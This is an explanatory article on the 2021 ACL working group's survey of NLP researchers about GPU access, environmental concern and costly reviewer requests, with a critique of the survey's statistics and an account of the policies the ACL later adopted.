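# The 2021 survey of NLP researchers on computing power, by Ji-Ung Lee, Roy Schwartz and colleagues

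## From "Green AI" to a questionnaire, 2019 to July 2021

In July 2021 a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) asked researchers how many chips they could run experiments on, how worried they were about their field's environmental footprint, and whether peer reviewers had demanded experiments they could not afford. The ACL is the main society for natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language, and runs the field's leading conferences. The group received 312 responses, and Lee, Puerto and colleagues published the results in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023).

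Roy Schwartz, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was a member of the working group and the contact for the survey. He is the ninth of the paper's eleven authors. He had also helped start the argument that led to the survey. In 2019, while at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, he and three colleagues wrote "Green AI", a position paper on the rising cost of research.

### Two concerns about compute

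Compute is the computing power that a researcher has or uses. In NLP it mostly comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most language models. Jesse Dodge, joint first author of "Green AI" with Schwartz, began his doctorate in 2013 and could often train his models on a used laptop, in minutes or perhaps an hour. He recalled in *Green AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast Practical AI with both of them as guests, that by 2019 many models no longer fitted on a single GPU.

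In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide was emitted in training several well-known models. They ran each model for up to a day, sampled the power that the chips drew, and multiplied it by the full training time that the model's developers had reported. They added 58% for data-centre overhead such as cooling, then converted the total to carbon dioxide at the US average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour. They estimated 192 pounds for one training run of a large Transformer, the type of network behind most recent language models. For the smaller version of BERT, a Google model that many NLP researchers were by then adapting to their own tasks, they estimated 1,438 pounds, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

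People remembered a much larger figure, the 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) emitted by a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design. A car emits about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, fuel included, so people compared the search's emissions to those of "five cars".

That estimate was far too high. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, showed that Strubell and colleagues had assumed every trial in the search used a large model with a batch size of 32,768. The real search used batches an eighth of that size and ran on Google's own chips, not the GPUs in the estimate. Patterson's group arrived at 3.2 tonnes, almost ninety times lower, and *Primer* (2021), a later paper on architecture search, starts from this figure. The correction came out in April 2021, three months before the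 survey, but it was not yet widely known. An attendee's account of that August's ACL conference, Meedan's *From ACL 2021 with love* (2021), still gives the five-car figure. Some respondents who told the working group that they worried about the environment probably had the old number in mind. The error does not affect the figures for single training runs.

The other concern was access to computing power. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, a language-analysis system that had won a best-paper award in 2018. Over 172 days they had launched 4,789 training jobs, which used 9,998 days of GPU time, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running nonstop for the whole period. Renting that much GPU time from a cloud provider would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Most of the models they studied had been developed outside universities, and they argued that researchers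 with good ideas but no large-scale compute would have to work on something else, while funding kept going to groups that were already well funded. They proposed a shared, publicly funded computing centre. They calculated that the hardware for their project would have cost $145,000, at about $20,000 per eight-GPU server. This was roughly half the price of on-demand cloud rental, and others could have used the hardware afterwards.

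All of this evidence shows what a project costs, and from that one can infer that many people cannot pay. The working group set out to count how many GPUs researchers had, which Strubell and colleagues had not done.

### The "Green AI" formula

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) took up both concerns in *Green AI*, a month or so after Strubell's paper had begun to circulate. They told Practical AI that Schwartz came to the subject through the environment and Dodge through inequality between research groups. They used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using ever more compute, and "Green AI" for research that treats efficiency as a main criterion alongside accuracy. They thought Red AI was valuable and did not want to stop it, but objected that it had crowded out Green AI. In a small sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 90% of the ACL papers aimed to improve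 accuracy and 10% to improve efficiency.

To show where the money and energy go, they wrote the cost of a research result, R, as a product:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to run the model on a single example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of training runs. Researchers usually train a model many times with different settings before choosing one. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

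Suppose a student trains a model once on 100,000 examples, using one unit of computation per example, or 100,000 units in total. She then switches to a model that needs twice as much computation per example, collects ten times as much data and tries 24 settings. None of these steps is unusual, but together they multiply the computation by 2 × 10 × 24 = 480, to 48 million units.

Strubell's logs allow a rough check on the last factor, H. One full training run of their system took 120 GPU-hours, and they estimated that tuning for a new dataset took 24 runs, or 2,880 hours, as the formula predicts. Multiplying 120 hours by all 4,789 jobs gives about 575,000 hours, but the actual total was 239,942 because many jobs were shorter than a full run and some crashed within minutes. Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification because different settings can require different amounts of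 computation. It also leaves out the number of passes that a training run makes over the data. Even so, it shows that the last run, which appears in the published paper, can be a tiny part of the total computation. The working group later asked about H under the name "model selection".

Schwartz and colleagues also wanted authors to report how much computation their results had required, measured in floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications a computer performs on decimal numbers. This count is the same on any machine. They had considered other measures, but carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, so the same experiment gives different figures in two countries, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) does not depend on hardware, but two models with equally many parameters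 can require very different amounts of computation. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that counting operations does not account for memory, and that a careless implementation of a model can need far more operations than a good one.

Schwartz was less sure about the climate part of the argument than the paper's reputation might suggest. He said on the podcast that he might agree with the objection that the most expensive experiments do little harm because so few people run them. He thought that inference, which means running finished models for searches, translations and recommendations, probably did more harm.

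### A working group at the ACL

Schwartz and Emma Strubell brought the two strands together when they chaired a new track on efficient methods at the 2021 conference of the ACL's European chapter (EACL). In their introduction to the track, *Green and Sustainable NLP*, they invited papers on methods that use less computing power and on better reporting of experiments. A track at one conference sets no rules for later ones, so the people involved wanted something more lasting.

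Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who sat on the ACL's executive committee, visited Schwartz's lab to give a talk and suggested that he try to change things through the society. Strubell, Dodge and Andreas Rücklé joined them, and the group met weekly. Schwartz described this at a seminar in June 2022, adding that the approach might not work generally because it relied on Gurevych's experience and position. The notes are in the seminar report by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*.

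She brought the matter to the executive committee early in 2021. ACL's *2021Q1 Minutes (public version)* (2021) list a fifteen-minute item on a possible policy for "efficient and green NLP" and record the decision that Gurevych would coordinate a working group and invite more members from industry and the Asia-Pacific region. By July, twelve people were signing the group's letters. Six of them later co-wrote the paper on the survey, and its other five authors all attended the 2022 seminar, where participants analysed the answers.

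*Efficient NLP Survey* (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021) invited members to take part and named Schwartz as the contact. It promised that answers would be anonymous, that the survey would take ten minutes, and that a summary would be presented at the ACL conference in August. The answers would inform the executive committee about members' priorities, but "the results of the survey will not determine the policy". The group's draft policy, *Efficient NLP policy document* (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021), circulated that autumn, likewise described its recommendations as guided only "in part" by the survey.

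The same letter was less neutral about the subject. It opened with the claim that the growth of compute was "excluding large parts of the community from experimenting with state-of-the-art models", though it described environmental concerns only as "potential". Members therefore read that compute was excluding researchers just before the group asked whether it had excluded them. This matters most for the questions about opinions and feelings. A preamble is unlikely to change how many GPUs someone reports, though it may well affect who responds.

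### Nineteen questions, 312 responses

The survey ran on Microsoft Forms from 12 to 29 July 2021. The original deadline was 23 July, so the group must have extended it by six days. It sent the link to ACL members by mass mailing and shared it on Twitter.

The questionnaire had 19 questions, 13 of them compulsory, in four parts: the respondent's background, the environment, access to compute, and peer review. Most offered a short list of answers, such as yes, no and unsure, or a five-point scale. Two asked for a number and three left room for comments.

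The central question asked for "a rough estimate of the average number of GPUs or equivalent accelerators" available to the respondent. It was optional, and anyone who could not give a number could leave it blank. Heads of research groups had to give the average per researcher. Lee, Schwartz and colleagues did not ask which GPUs people had. A gaming card in a desktop computer counts as one GPU, as does a data-centre chip several times as fast or a GPU shared with a whole department.

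Of the respondents, 53.5% had been active in the ACL community for one to five years. By job, 38.5% were students, 34.3% were academic postdocs or group leaders, and 24.7% worked in industry, which the questionnaire split into small and large. The remaining eight people chose "other", and Lee and colleagues moved each of them to the nearest group before testing for differences by seniority and job sector. Of the responses, 45.8% came from the Americas, 40.4% from Europe and the Middle East, 13.8% from Asia and Australia, and none from Africa. Lee and colleagues judged this spread too uneven to compare regions.

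It is hard to say how well the 312 respondents represent the field, because no one knows how many people saw the invitation. Their number is equal to 8% of the 3,699 ACL members recorded on 7 July 2021 in the society's *Membership report 2012 2021 Summer Statistics* (2021). But two of the year's large conferences were still to come, and most people join when they register for a conference, according to Rasmussen (2021) in *2021Q3 Reports*, the ACL office's summary for that summer. The share is 5% if the 6,246 members of 2020 are used instead. Neither percentage is a response rate, because anyone on Twitter could follow the link, and the society's mailing system could reach non-members, according to the information officer's section of ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021).

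The membership figures at least show which groups were underrepresented. Students made up 53% of members but 38.5% of respondents, and the Asia-Pacific region 26% of members but about 14% of respondents. The survey had no respondents from Africa, which reflects the ACL's small membership there more than members ignoring the survey. ACL's *Memberships 2021 by Country SUMMER* (2021) lists 31 members on the continent, so a random draw of 312 members would have included two or three of them on average, and none about one time in fifteen.

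Self-selection would make the shortage look worse than it was, because a researcher who has just given up on an experiment for lack of GPUs has more reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than one who has plenty. The missing students may have the opposite effect, if they have fewer GPUs than their supervisors. Nobody can tell from the data which effect is larger. Lee and colleagues write that theirs is "by no means a representative study" of the community, call the disparities they found "more indicative than representative", and advise against basing any measure on the survey alone.

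The answers date from July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though it is easy to assume they are more recent. At the June 2022 seminar the organisers still hoped to publish that year, but the paper appeared in June 2023 and was revised in November. It cites 2023 work on ever larger models and on the plight of academic researchers alongside the 2021 percentages.

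## What respondents reported in July 2021 about GPUs and the environment

### How many GPUs people had

Of the 312 respondents, 229 gave a number of GPUs. Their answers add up to about 11,200, or 49 each on average, but most people had far fewer. Lee and colleagues found that 62% had fewer than eight. They also found that 87.8% of the people who answered had just 9.7% of all the GPUs, while 15 people with more than 100 each had 85.6%. In people and chips, those percentages come to roughly the following:

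| Group | People | GPUs in total | GPUs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 87.8% with the fewest GPUs | 201 | 1,090 | 5 |
| In between | 13 | 530 | 40 |
| More than 100 GPUs each | 15 | 9,590 | 640 |

Lee and colleagues chose eight GPUs as a yardstick because another team had used clever techniques to train BERT on that many in 24 hours. Researchers with fewer could still fine-tune models, which means briefly training an existing model further for a particular task. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, took about seven minutes on one GPU to reach 85% accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Lee and colleagues estimated that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch took 1,000 GPUs or more, running for days or weeks. Most respondents therefore depended on others to train and release large models.

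Only five people had 1,000 GPUs or more, and the largest answer was 3,000. Together, these five had at least 7,000 GPUs (3,000 plus four times 1,000) and at most about 8,600, because the other ten people in the top group had over 100 each. That is between 62% and 77% of the total. Without the five, the average drops from 49 GPUs to between 12 and 19. If the person who answered 3,000 had meant 300, the total would fall by almost a quarter. The share of people with fewer than eight GPUs, 62%, is much more reliable, since no single answer can change it by more than half a percentage point.

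The total of 11,200 may also count the same GPU more than once. If ten students share a cluster of 40 GPUs and each answers 40, they add 400 to the total. If each answers with a fair share of 4, they add 40. The head of their lab would also answer 4, because lab heads were asked for an average per researcher. Two of the people who reported 1,000 GPUs could work at the same company and have counted the same machines. The total also counts fast and slow GPUs equally.

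Another 83 people left the question blank. Some may rent GPUs by the hour or draw on a company-wide pool, in which case the answers leave out some people with greater access to GPUs. Others may not have known the answer.

### Blocked experiments

In the year before the survey, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects because they lacked compute. Another 36.2% had not had this problem, and the rest were unsure.

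Many respondents also had trouble reproducing earlier results, which means repeating a published experiment to see whether it comes out the same. NLP researchers do this routinely because they usually have to compare a new method with older ones. Lack of compute often or always prevented 34.3% of respondents from reproducing results, and sometimes prevented another 41.4%. Only 7.7% never had the problem.

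The survey also asked respondents how often they felt that more compute would have led the community to value their work more, for example by accepting a paper it had rejected. The answers were 34.3% "often" or "always", 34.3% "sometimes" and 31.4% "rarely" or "never". Respondents were guessing what reviewers would have done, and the slant of the invitation from Arase and colleagues may have influenced their answers.

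The question about blocked experiments is more concrete, but it measures the gap between what people wanted to run and what they could run. A researcher with 200 GPUs who wants to train a giant model is blocked, while one with two GPUs who only fine-tunes small models is not. Lee and colleagues compared the answers by seniority and job sector but not by number of GPUs, so it is unclear whether the 57.4% were mainly the people with the least hardware.

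Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU numbers of any sector, yet they had the least trouble running their experiments. Lee and colleagues remark on this "stark contrast", but their conclusion names small-industry researchers, along with students, as the people who suffer most from a lack of resources. For small industry that seems wrong, or at least it relies on the GPU count alone and ignores what the same people said about their work. Perhaps they choose problems that fit their hardware or rent more when they need it, but the survey had no question about this.

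### Academia and industry

Lee and colleagues checked whether companies had the GPUs and universities did not, as many NLP academics felt. They concluded that they had "no evidence" of industry having significantly more compute than academia, apart from a few extreme cases, about 6% of respondents. However, their own statistics suggest that industry did have more.

They compared the five job sectors in two steps, starting with a Kruskal-Wallis test. This test puts all the answers in order, from the fewest GPUs to the most, and replaces each answer with its rank. The person with 3,000 GPUs gets rank 229, and would get the same rank with 30,000. If every sector had similar access, the average rank in each would be close to the overall average, which is 115. The test adds up how far the sectors stray from it:

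H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(r̄ᵢ − r̄)²

N is the number of people (229), nᵢ is the number of people in sector i, r̄ᵢ is that sector's average rank, and r̄ is the overall average rank. Σ means "add up over all five sectors". In practice, H also includes a small correction for tied answers. The more the sectors differ, the larger H is. If there were no real differences, H would exceed 9.488 only 5% of the time.

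For GPU numbers, H was 16.976. Lee and colleagues write that the hypothesis of no difference therefore "cannot be rejected", but under the rule in their own footnote, a value above the threshold rejects it. This is probably a slip, because they went on to follow-up tests that they had planned to run only after a rejection. The result is not borderline. According to a standard table, *χ2 distribution critical values*, chance alone would produce an H this high between 0.1% and 0.25% of the time, and the exact figure is about 0.2%.

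A Kruskal-Wallis test can show that the sectors differ somewhere, but not which ones. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each pair of sectors with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sectors did not really differ. Five sectors make ten pairs, and with ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. To reduce that risk, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, and accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.005.

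Welch's test found no significant difference between any pair of groups. The p-value was 0.083 for large industry against academic group leaders and 0.085 for large industry against small industry, so neither difference would have been significant even at the looser threshold of 0.05. The problem is that Welch's test uses the raw numbers of GPUs rather than ranks, so a few enormous numbers can distort the result.

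An invented example shows how one very large answer can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 39 people at large companies have 20 GPUs each and one more has 3,000, while 80 students have four each. Everyone at a company has at least five times as many GPUs as any student, but Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.23, far from significant, because the one huge answer raises the uncertainty about the company average almost as fast as it raises the average itself. Without that answer, the difference would be unmistakable.

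In *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, Wisler and Ghosh (2026) show that as one value in a one-sample or paired test grows, the test statistic approaches 1 and the p-value approaches 0.32, however strong the evidence in the rest of the data. The same algebra applies to Welch's test when one of the two groups contains a huge value.

The effect can occur with values less extreme than 3,000 GPUs. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, drew two samples from skewed distributions, one with a typical value four times that of the other. An ordinary t-test on the raw numbers gave a p-value of 0.22. When they took logarithms first, so that going from 2 to 20 counts as much as going from 200 to 2,000, the test gave 0.015. Logarithms seem more sensible for GPUs too, since ten more make a big difference to a student with two and hardly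 any to someone with 1,000.

They also caution against standard outlier tests on skewed data. In 12 of their 20 simulated datasets, such a test flagged the largest value even though it was a normal part of the distribution. Lee and colleagues used a different rule. They took the range that contains the middle half of the answers and flagged any answer above it by more than one and a half times the range's width. In bell-shaped data, this rule would flag about one person in 290 at the top end. Here it flagged 13.1% of people, everyone with more than 22 GPUs, which includes anyone with three eight-GPU servers. When about one person in eight is an outlier, the distribution has a long tail. Large industry had the highest percentage of people in that tail, so its advantage can't be dismissed as the effect of outliers.

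Dunn's test would have been a better follow-up because it compares pairs of groups using the same ranking as the Kruskal-Wallis test. According to the documentation for rstatix's *dunn_test* function in R, it is the appropriate test after Kruskal-Wallis. Lee and colleagues offer their data on request to anyone who states a purpose, so someone could still run the test.

Even with a better test, a non-significant result would not have shown that the sectors were equal. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, writes that around half of scientific papers make this mistake, and recommends an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, for instance a factor of two in GPUs, and checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. Because five people had most of the GPUs, the averages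 in this survey could have ruled out at most large differences.

Researchers at large companies probably tended to have more GPUs than everyone else. Lee and colleagues also describe this pattern in their sector-by-sector account of the answers, before the pairwise tests. A comparison of all industry with all academia might well show no difference, because small companies were about as short of GPUs as universities were. In *Resource Democratization*, a later survey of more than 500 AI researchers, academics and industry researchers also differed little, though that comparison was of how much access to compute concerned them.

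On a different question, the difference between one pair of sectors did meet the 0.005 threshold. Students reported failing to reproduce earlier results for lack of compute more often than researchers in large industry did (p = 0.002). The difference between students and academic group leaders did not meet the threshold (p = 0.026). Respondents answered this question on a five-step scale from "never" to "always", so no single person can dominate the average and Welch's test works as it should.

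Yet the Kruskal-Wallis result for this question, an H of 12.486, is weaker than the one for GPU numbers. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for GPU numbers. The paper still reports a significant gap between two sectors only for this question, probably because Welch's test suited one set of answers and not the other. Seniority, measured in years of activity in the ACL community, made no significant difference to the answers to either question.

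### Concern about the environment

More than half of respondents (56.1%) were moderately or very concerned about the environmental footprint of NLP. Another 33.3% were slightly or somewhat concerned, and 10.6% were not concerned at all.

Respondents then chose what they considered most pressing, and could give more than one answer. Training came first with 75.3%, followed by model selection with 59.9% and inference with 20.2%, while 6.1% chose "none". Of all respondents, 39.7% chose only training and model selection. Six people wrote in "hyperparameter tuning", or trying out different settings, which amounts to model selection. Six others wrote in travel.

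People in large industry were typically "somewhat" concerned, one step lower on the scale than people in the other sectors, though this difference was not statistically significant. Both industry groups worried more about inference than academics did, and much less about model selection, probably because of the work they do. A company may run a finished model millions of times, while a doctoral student may train dozens of versions of a model and never put it into service. The question was about the impact of "NLP", which could mean the research or the products, so people may well have thought of whichever they knew best.

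Eighty-one people explained their answers. Those who chose inference argued that industry spends most of its computing time on it, so it must use the most resources. Others said there were already various ways to make inference efficient.

Most of the unconcerned respondents who gave a reason thought that NLP research was negligible compared with other causes of climate change, such as air travel, cars and heavier computation in other sciences. By the conversion factors that Strubell and colleagues used, five GPUs drawing 250 watts each and running all year would cause about 16,500 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as ten passengers flying across the United States. Few people keep their GPUs that busy. At a tenth of that use, a typical respondent's GPUs would match about one passenger's flight a year. Someone who flies to a conference or two a year would therefore cause less carbon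 dioxide by computing than by flying, but the amount from computing would not be negligible in comparison. The field's emissions from both are small on a world scale because it has only several thousand people.

Several of the unconcerned respondents also thought the ACL was the wrong body to deal with climate change. Some respondents preferred to push for regulation because big technology companies might ignore a scholarly society's decisions. The GPU numbers give this view some support. If emissions roughly follow the number of GPUs, the 15 people with the most GPUs produce most of the emissions, and rules that made 200 others use less computing power would reduce the total only slightly.

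Respondents who blamed training and model selection wrote that the pressure to beat the best published score makes researchers try one setting after another. They also wrote that research and development produces many different models that nobody deploys, some of them built only for debugging. Part of the pressure to beat published scores comes from reviewers and conferences, over which the ACL has some control.

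## Peer review: what respondents wanted and what the ACL adopted, 2021 to 2026

### Requests for expensive experiments

Before an NLP conference accepts a paper, a few anonymous researchers review it, and they often ask for more experiments. Authors who cannot afford these experiments risk rejection. The working group therefore asked whether, in the past three years, reviewers had requested experiments that were too expensive for the respondent's budget. Of the respondents, 30.1% (about 94 people) answered yes, 52.6% answered no, and about 17% were not sure. Lee and colleagues report that 77 people, most of those affected, had received such requests more than once.

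The 30.1% is hard to interpret because the questionnaire did not ask how many papers people had submitted. Many respondents were fairly new to the community, and a student with one submission has had little chance to receive such a request. The share among people who submit regularly is probably higher. Researchers at small companies received fewer requests than academic postdocs, but the difference (p = 0.024) does not meet the paper's significance threshold of 0.005. It may partly explain why researchers at small companies had the least trouble running their experiments.

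Of those who answered the follow-up question, 65.9% thought the criticism was unjustified, meaning that their cheaper experiments had already supported the paper's main claims. They were judging criticism of their own work, so the true share may be lower. Only about a fifth of all respondents (30.1% × 65.9%) had received a request that they could not afford and considered unjustified, far fewer than the 57.4% who had been unable to run an important experiment. Lee and colleagues nevertheless rank such requests and the lack of resources to reproduce results as the two most pressing issues in the survey.

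Most respondents (83.7%) wanted reviewers to justify their requests by explaining which claim lacked evidence and how the new experiment would provide it. Under such a rule, a reviewer could still give detailed reasons for a pointless experiment, but one who has to name the unsupported claim may notice that there isn't one. For example, if a paper claims that a method speeds up small models, that claim does not depend on a test with a model a hundred times larger. If the paper claims that the method speeds up language models in general, the request is reasonable, but the authors could narrow the claim instead of running the experiment.

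### Support for other remedies

The working group also asked about several other ideas:

| Proposal | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| A conference track for efficient methods (would consider submitting to it) | 89.8% |
| Smaller versions of pretrained models, released with the large ones (would benefit their work) | 75.6% |
| A visible mark in the proceedings for papers that release a model | 59.3% |
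| Instructions to reviewers to reward papers that release a model or promise to | 50.6% |
| An award for the best artifact, such as a model or dataset | 42.6% |
| Authors to justify how they spent their compute budget | 41% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because of how the questions were worded. Respondents answered the question about reviewers' justifications "as an author", who would benefit from the reviewers' extra work. They answered the question about budgets "as a reader", although many of them would have to write the budget justifications themselves. On the budget question, 35.9% were unsure. People with up to five years in the community liked the idea more than their seniors did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey had no question about whether respondents, as reviewers, would accept the extra work of justifying their own requests.

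The 89.8% support for an efficiency track is also weak evidence of how many papers one would attract. The question was whether people would consider submitting to such a track if they had suitable work, and saying yes committed them to nothing. The result does show that few people objected to a track.

A pretrained model has already been trained on large amounts of text, and others can adapt it. A researcher with one GPU cannot rerun an experiment on a pretrained model that needs dozens, but could use a smaller version of the same design to check whether the effect appears there too. This check is only partial, since some effects may appear only in the larger model.

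Besides models, respondents asked in their comments for code, documentation of training data, and the outputs of systems, so that others could compare results without rerunning the systems. They also wanted checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training and are useful for studying how it learns. Twelve comments suggested making release of such material a condition of acceptance.

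Deciding when to require authors to release code and models is difficult. If authors submit them with the paper, reviewers can examine them, but the files can reveal who wrote the paper, which reviewers are not supposed to know. If authors wait until after acceptance, they stay anonymous during review, but reviewers have to trust that they will release the code and models as promised.

Eleven of the 67 people who left general comments wrote about how the field evaluates models, which is often by a single score. One remedy is to plot each model's performance against the compute it needs and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A small model can be on the frontier without being the most accurate. Seven people thought the field had drifted from research towards engineering. One suggestion was for authors to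 state a hypothesis and test it with as little compute as possible.

Lee and colleagues made two further proposals of their own. One was a badge for papers that release a small version of their model, which would give authors public credit for a step that mostly benefits others. The other was to tell reviewers to consider a paper's reported compute budget before asking for more experiments, so that they would not ask a team with four GPUs for an experiment that needs 400.

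The second proposal works for experiments that would be nice to have. When a claim depends on an expensive experiment, the reviewer should still object if it is missing, because the authors' lack of money does not make the claim better supported. A reported budget can also help reviewers guess who the authors are, since few university groups have 1,000 GPUs.

### The Efficient NLP Policy

The working group had turned its ideas into a policy long before the paper came out. It presented the ideas at the ACL's business meeting in August 2021, and Arase and colleagues then invited comments on a written draft until 19 November. The group also consulted an advisory panel that included people its members disagreed with. The executive committee approved the ACL Efficient NLP Policy on 2 April 2022, according to ACL's published resolutions. In ACL's *Newsletter 2022* (2022), the secretary describes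 the policy's aim as promoting "ways that the ACL community can reduce the computational costs of NLP".

Schwartz listed the policy's three recommendations at the June 2022 seminar, as Dodge and colleagues record:

- add instructions for reviewers and authors, and a question on the review form
- add an efficiency track permanently to all future conferences
- encourage authors to submit code and data, using badges

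Smaller versions of pretrained models are not on this list, although three quarters of respondents thought they would benefit from them.

Conference organisers could ignore all three. Each conference's programme chairs set its rules and choose its papers. The executive invites them, but Schwartz explained that they could disregard its policy documents, so the group might have to persuade them one by one. Anna Rogers of the University of Copenhagen pointed out that, because each conference has new chairs, a change lasts only if people see it as an improvement. The group hoped to have the recommendations written into the handbook for conference organisers. ACL's *Conference Handbook* now lists the policy among 16 that conferences "must follow", though this does not ensure that organisers read it.

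Alexander Koller of Saarland University suggested ACL Rolling Review (ARR) as a more reliable route. In this shared reviewing system, authors submit a paper to a common pool and later offer it, with its reviews, to a conference. The ACL executive controls ARR, so a rule adopted there does not depend on each year's programme chairs.

Not everyone at the seminar thought reviewing was the right place to intervene. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face worried that large research groups might leave peer review. He was also more concerned about carbon emissions than about efficiency, which already interested many people. He thought researchers' desire for more GPUs conflicted with reducing emissions. Giving more GPUs to the survey respondents who had fewer than eight would make access fairer but increase emissions unless others used less. Smaller models and fewer unnecessary experiments would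 help with both access and emissions.

### The efficiency track and the badges

Lee and colleagues write that an efficiency track "was implemented at EMNLP 2022", following up on the survey. EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, is one of the field's largest. But conferences had such tracks or subject areas before the survey. On 10 September 2020, EACL's *Conference News* (2020) listed the efficiency track that Schwartz and Strubell chaired. NAACL's *Final Call For Papers* (2020), for the 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter, includes "Green NLP" among its topics. The call for papers for EMNLP 2021, *Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2021), includes the area "Efficient Methods for NLP" and had a deadline two months before the survey opened.

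The 2022 call from EMNLP has the same area under the same name. ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) lists an industry track, a compulsory section on limitations and a better web interface as innovations for that year's EMNLP, but not the efficiency track. The survey may have helped to keep the track going, but it did not create it. In November 2026, ACL Rolling Review's call for papers still included "Efficient Methods for NLP" as an area, and authors could also label their paper as a contribution to work with little compute.

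The badges are more likely to be a result of the working group's efforts. NAACL offered three in 2022, described in its *reproducibility track*. Authors earned the first by linking to their code and the second by linking to a trained model. The organisers checked the links but did not run anything. For the third, authors packaged their model so that a server could run it automatically and compare its output with a result in the paper.

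NAACL awarded the badges only after accepting a paper, which avoided the problem of anonymity. Reviewers therefore could not take the code or models into account. The badges were also voluntary, so NAACL did not penalize authors who released nothing.

Jesse Dodge belonged to both the working group and the badge committee, and the most popular reward for releasing models in the survey had been a visible mark. However, NAACL opened badge applications on 7 April 2022, only five days after the executive approved the policy, so the committee must have planned the badges before the approval. It could also base them on the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery, a much larger society for computer scientists.

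NAACL awarded 175 badges for code, 98 for models and 20 for reproducible results. Lee and colleagues call this a success, but many of the authors would probably have released their code anyway. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyzed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, before the badges existed, and found that about half of submissions reported open-sourcing their code. The badges for reproducible results are better evidence of extra effort, but there were only 20 of them.

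In its 2026 call, ARR encourages but does not require authors to submit code and data, and it does not mention badges. Conferences would award badges after acceptance, so some may still do so, but unlike the efficiency track, badges have not become part of the shared system.

### The checklist

Authors who submit to ARR must also complete the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which covers ethics, data and experiments and includes a question about the computational budget. The checklist originated separately from the survey. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the 2022 programme chairs developed it with Dodge, Rogers, two other researchers and the ACL's ethics committee, mainly to make ethics reviews more consistent and to start them earlier. They drew on three existing checklists, one of them from a 2019 paper by Dodge, Schwartz and colleagues on reporting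 experiments.

EMNLP was already using a version of that 2019 checklist before the survey. In 2021 it asked authors what hardware they had used, what their models' runtime or energy use was, and how many settings they had tried. Schwartz therefore influenced what authors report about compute through a paper he co-wrote two years before the survey.

At the 2022 seminar, Dodge presented figures showing that papers with more items ticked on the checklist were accepted more often. The seminar report cites this as a sign that the checklist led to better research, but the figures don't establish that. Careful authors may both write better papers and tick more boxes, and some reviewers, who could see the answers, may have given credit for them directly.

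The checklist has since become stricter. In 2021, EMNLP did not require papers to meet every criterion, but ARR can now reject a paper without review if its checklist is incomplete or misleading.

### What reviewers may ask for in 2026

The reviewer guidelines of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) come close to what 83.7% of respondents wanted. Under heading H13, ARR tells reviewers that a paper needs only enough evidence to support its claims. Any other experiment belongs under "suggestions" and is no reason to reject the paper. Reviewers who believe a claim needs an extra comparison to support it must justify this in the review.

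The survey may not be the reason for this rule. H13 is part of a list of common reviewing mistakes that ARR collected "over the past conferences", so its wording may be older than the survey. EMNLP's 2021 call for papers already had a narrower rule that authors did not have to run extra experiments to compare their work in detail with papers less than three months old.

Since October 2024, authors have also been able to report problems with a review, including requests that go against H13, to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviewing. The area chair decides whether the complaint has merit and takes it into account when summing up the reviews. This goes further than the survey's proposal, which had no procedure for dealing with reviewers who gave no justification.

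H13 does not mention cost. Reviewers may ask for an experiment the authors cannot afford if the paper's claim depends on it, but should not insist on any other experiment, however cheap. This is a sounder test than the authors' budget, which Lee and colleagues wanted reviewers to consider, but it gives no special protection to people with few GPUs.

The next rule, H14, covers reviewers' frequent requests for a comparison with a closed model such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can use but not inspect. The working group did not ask about these requests separately. ARR considers them reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claims. It objects on scientific grounds, because the developers of a closed model may have trained it on the test questions, and outsiders cannot check unless the developers have published enough about the training data. The rule also helps authors with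 small budgets, who may have to pay for every question they send to such a model.

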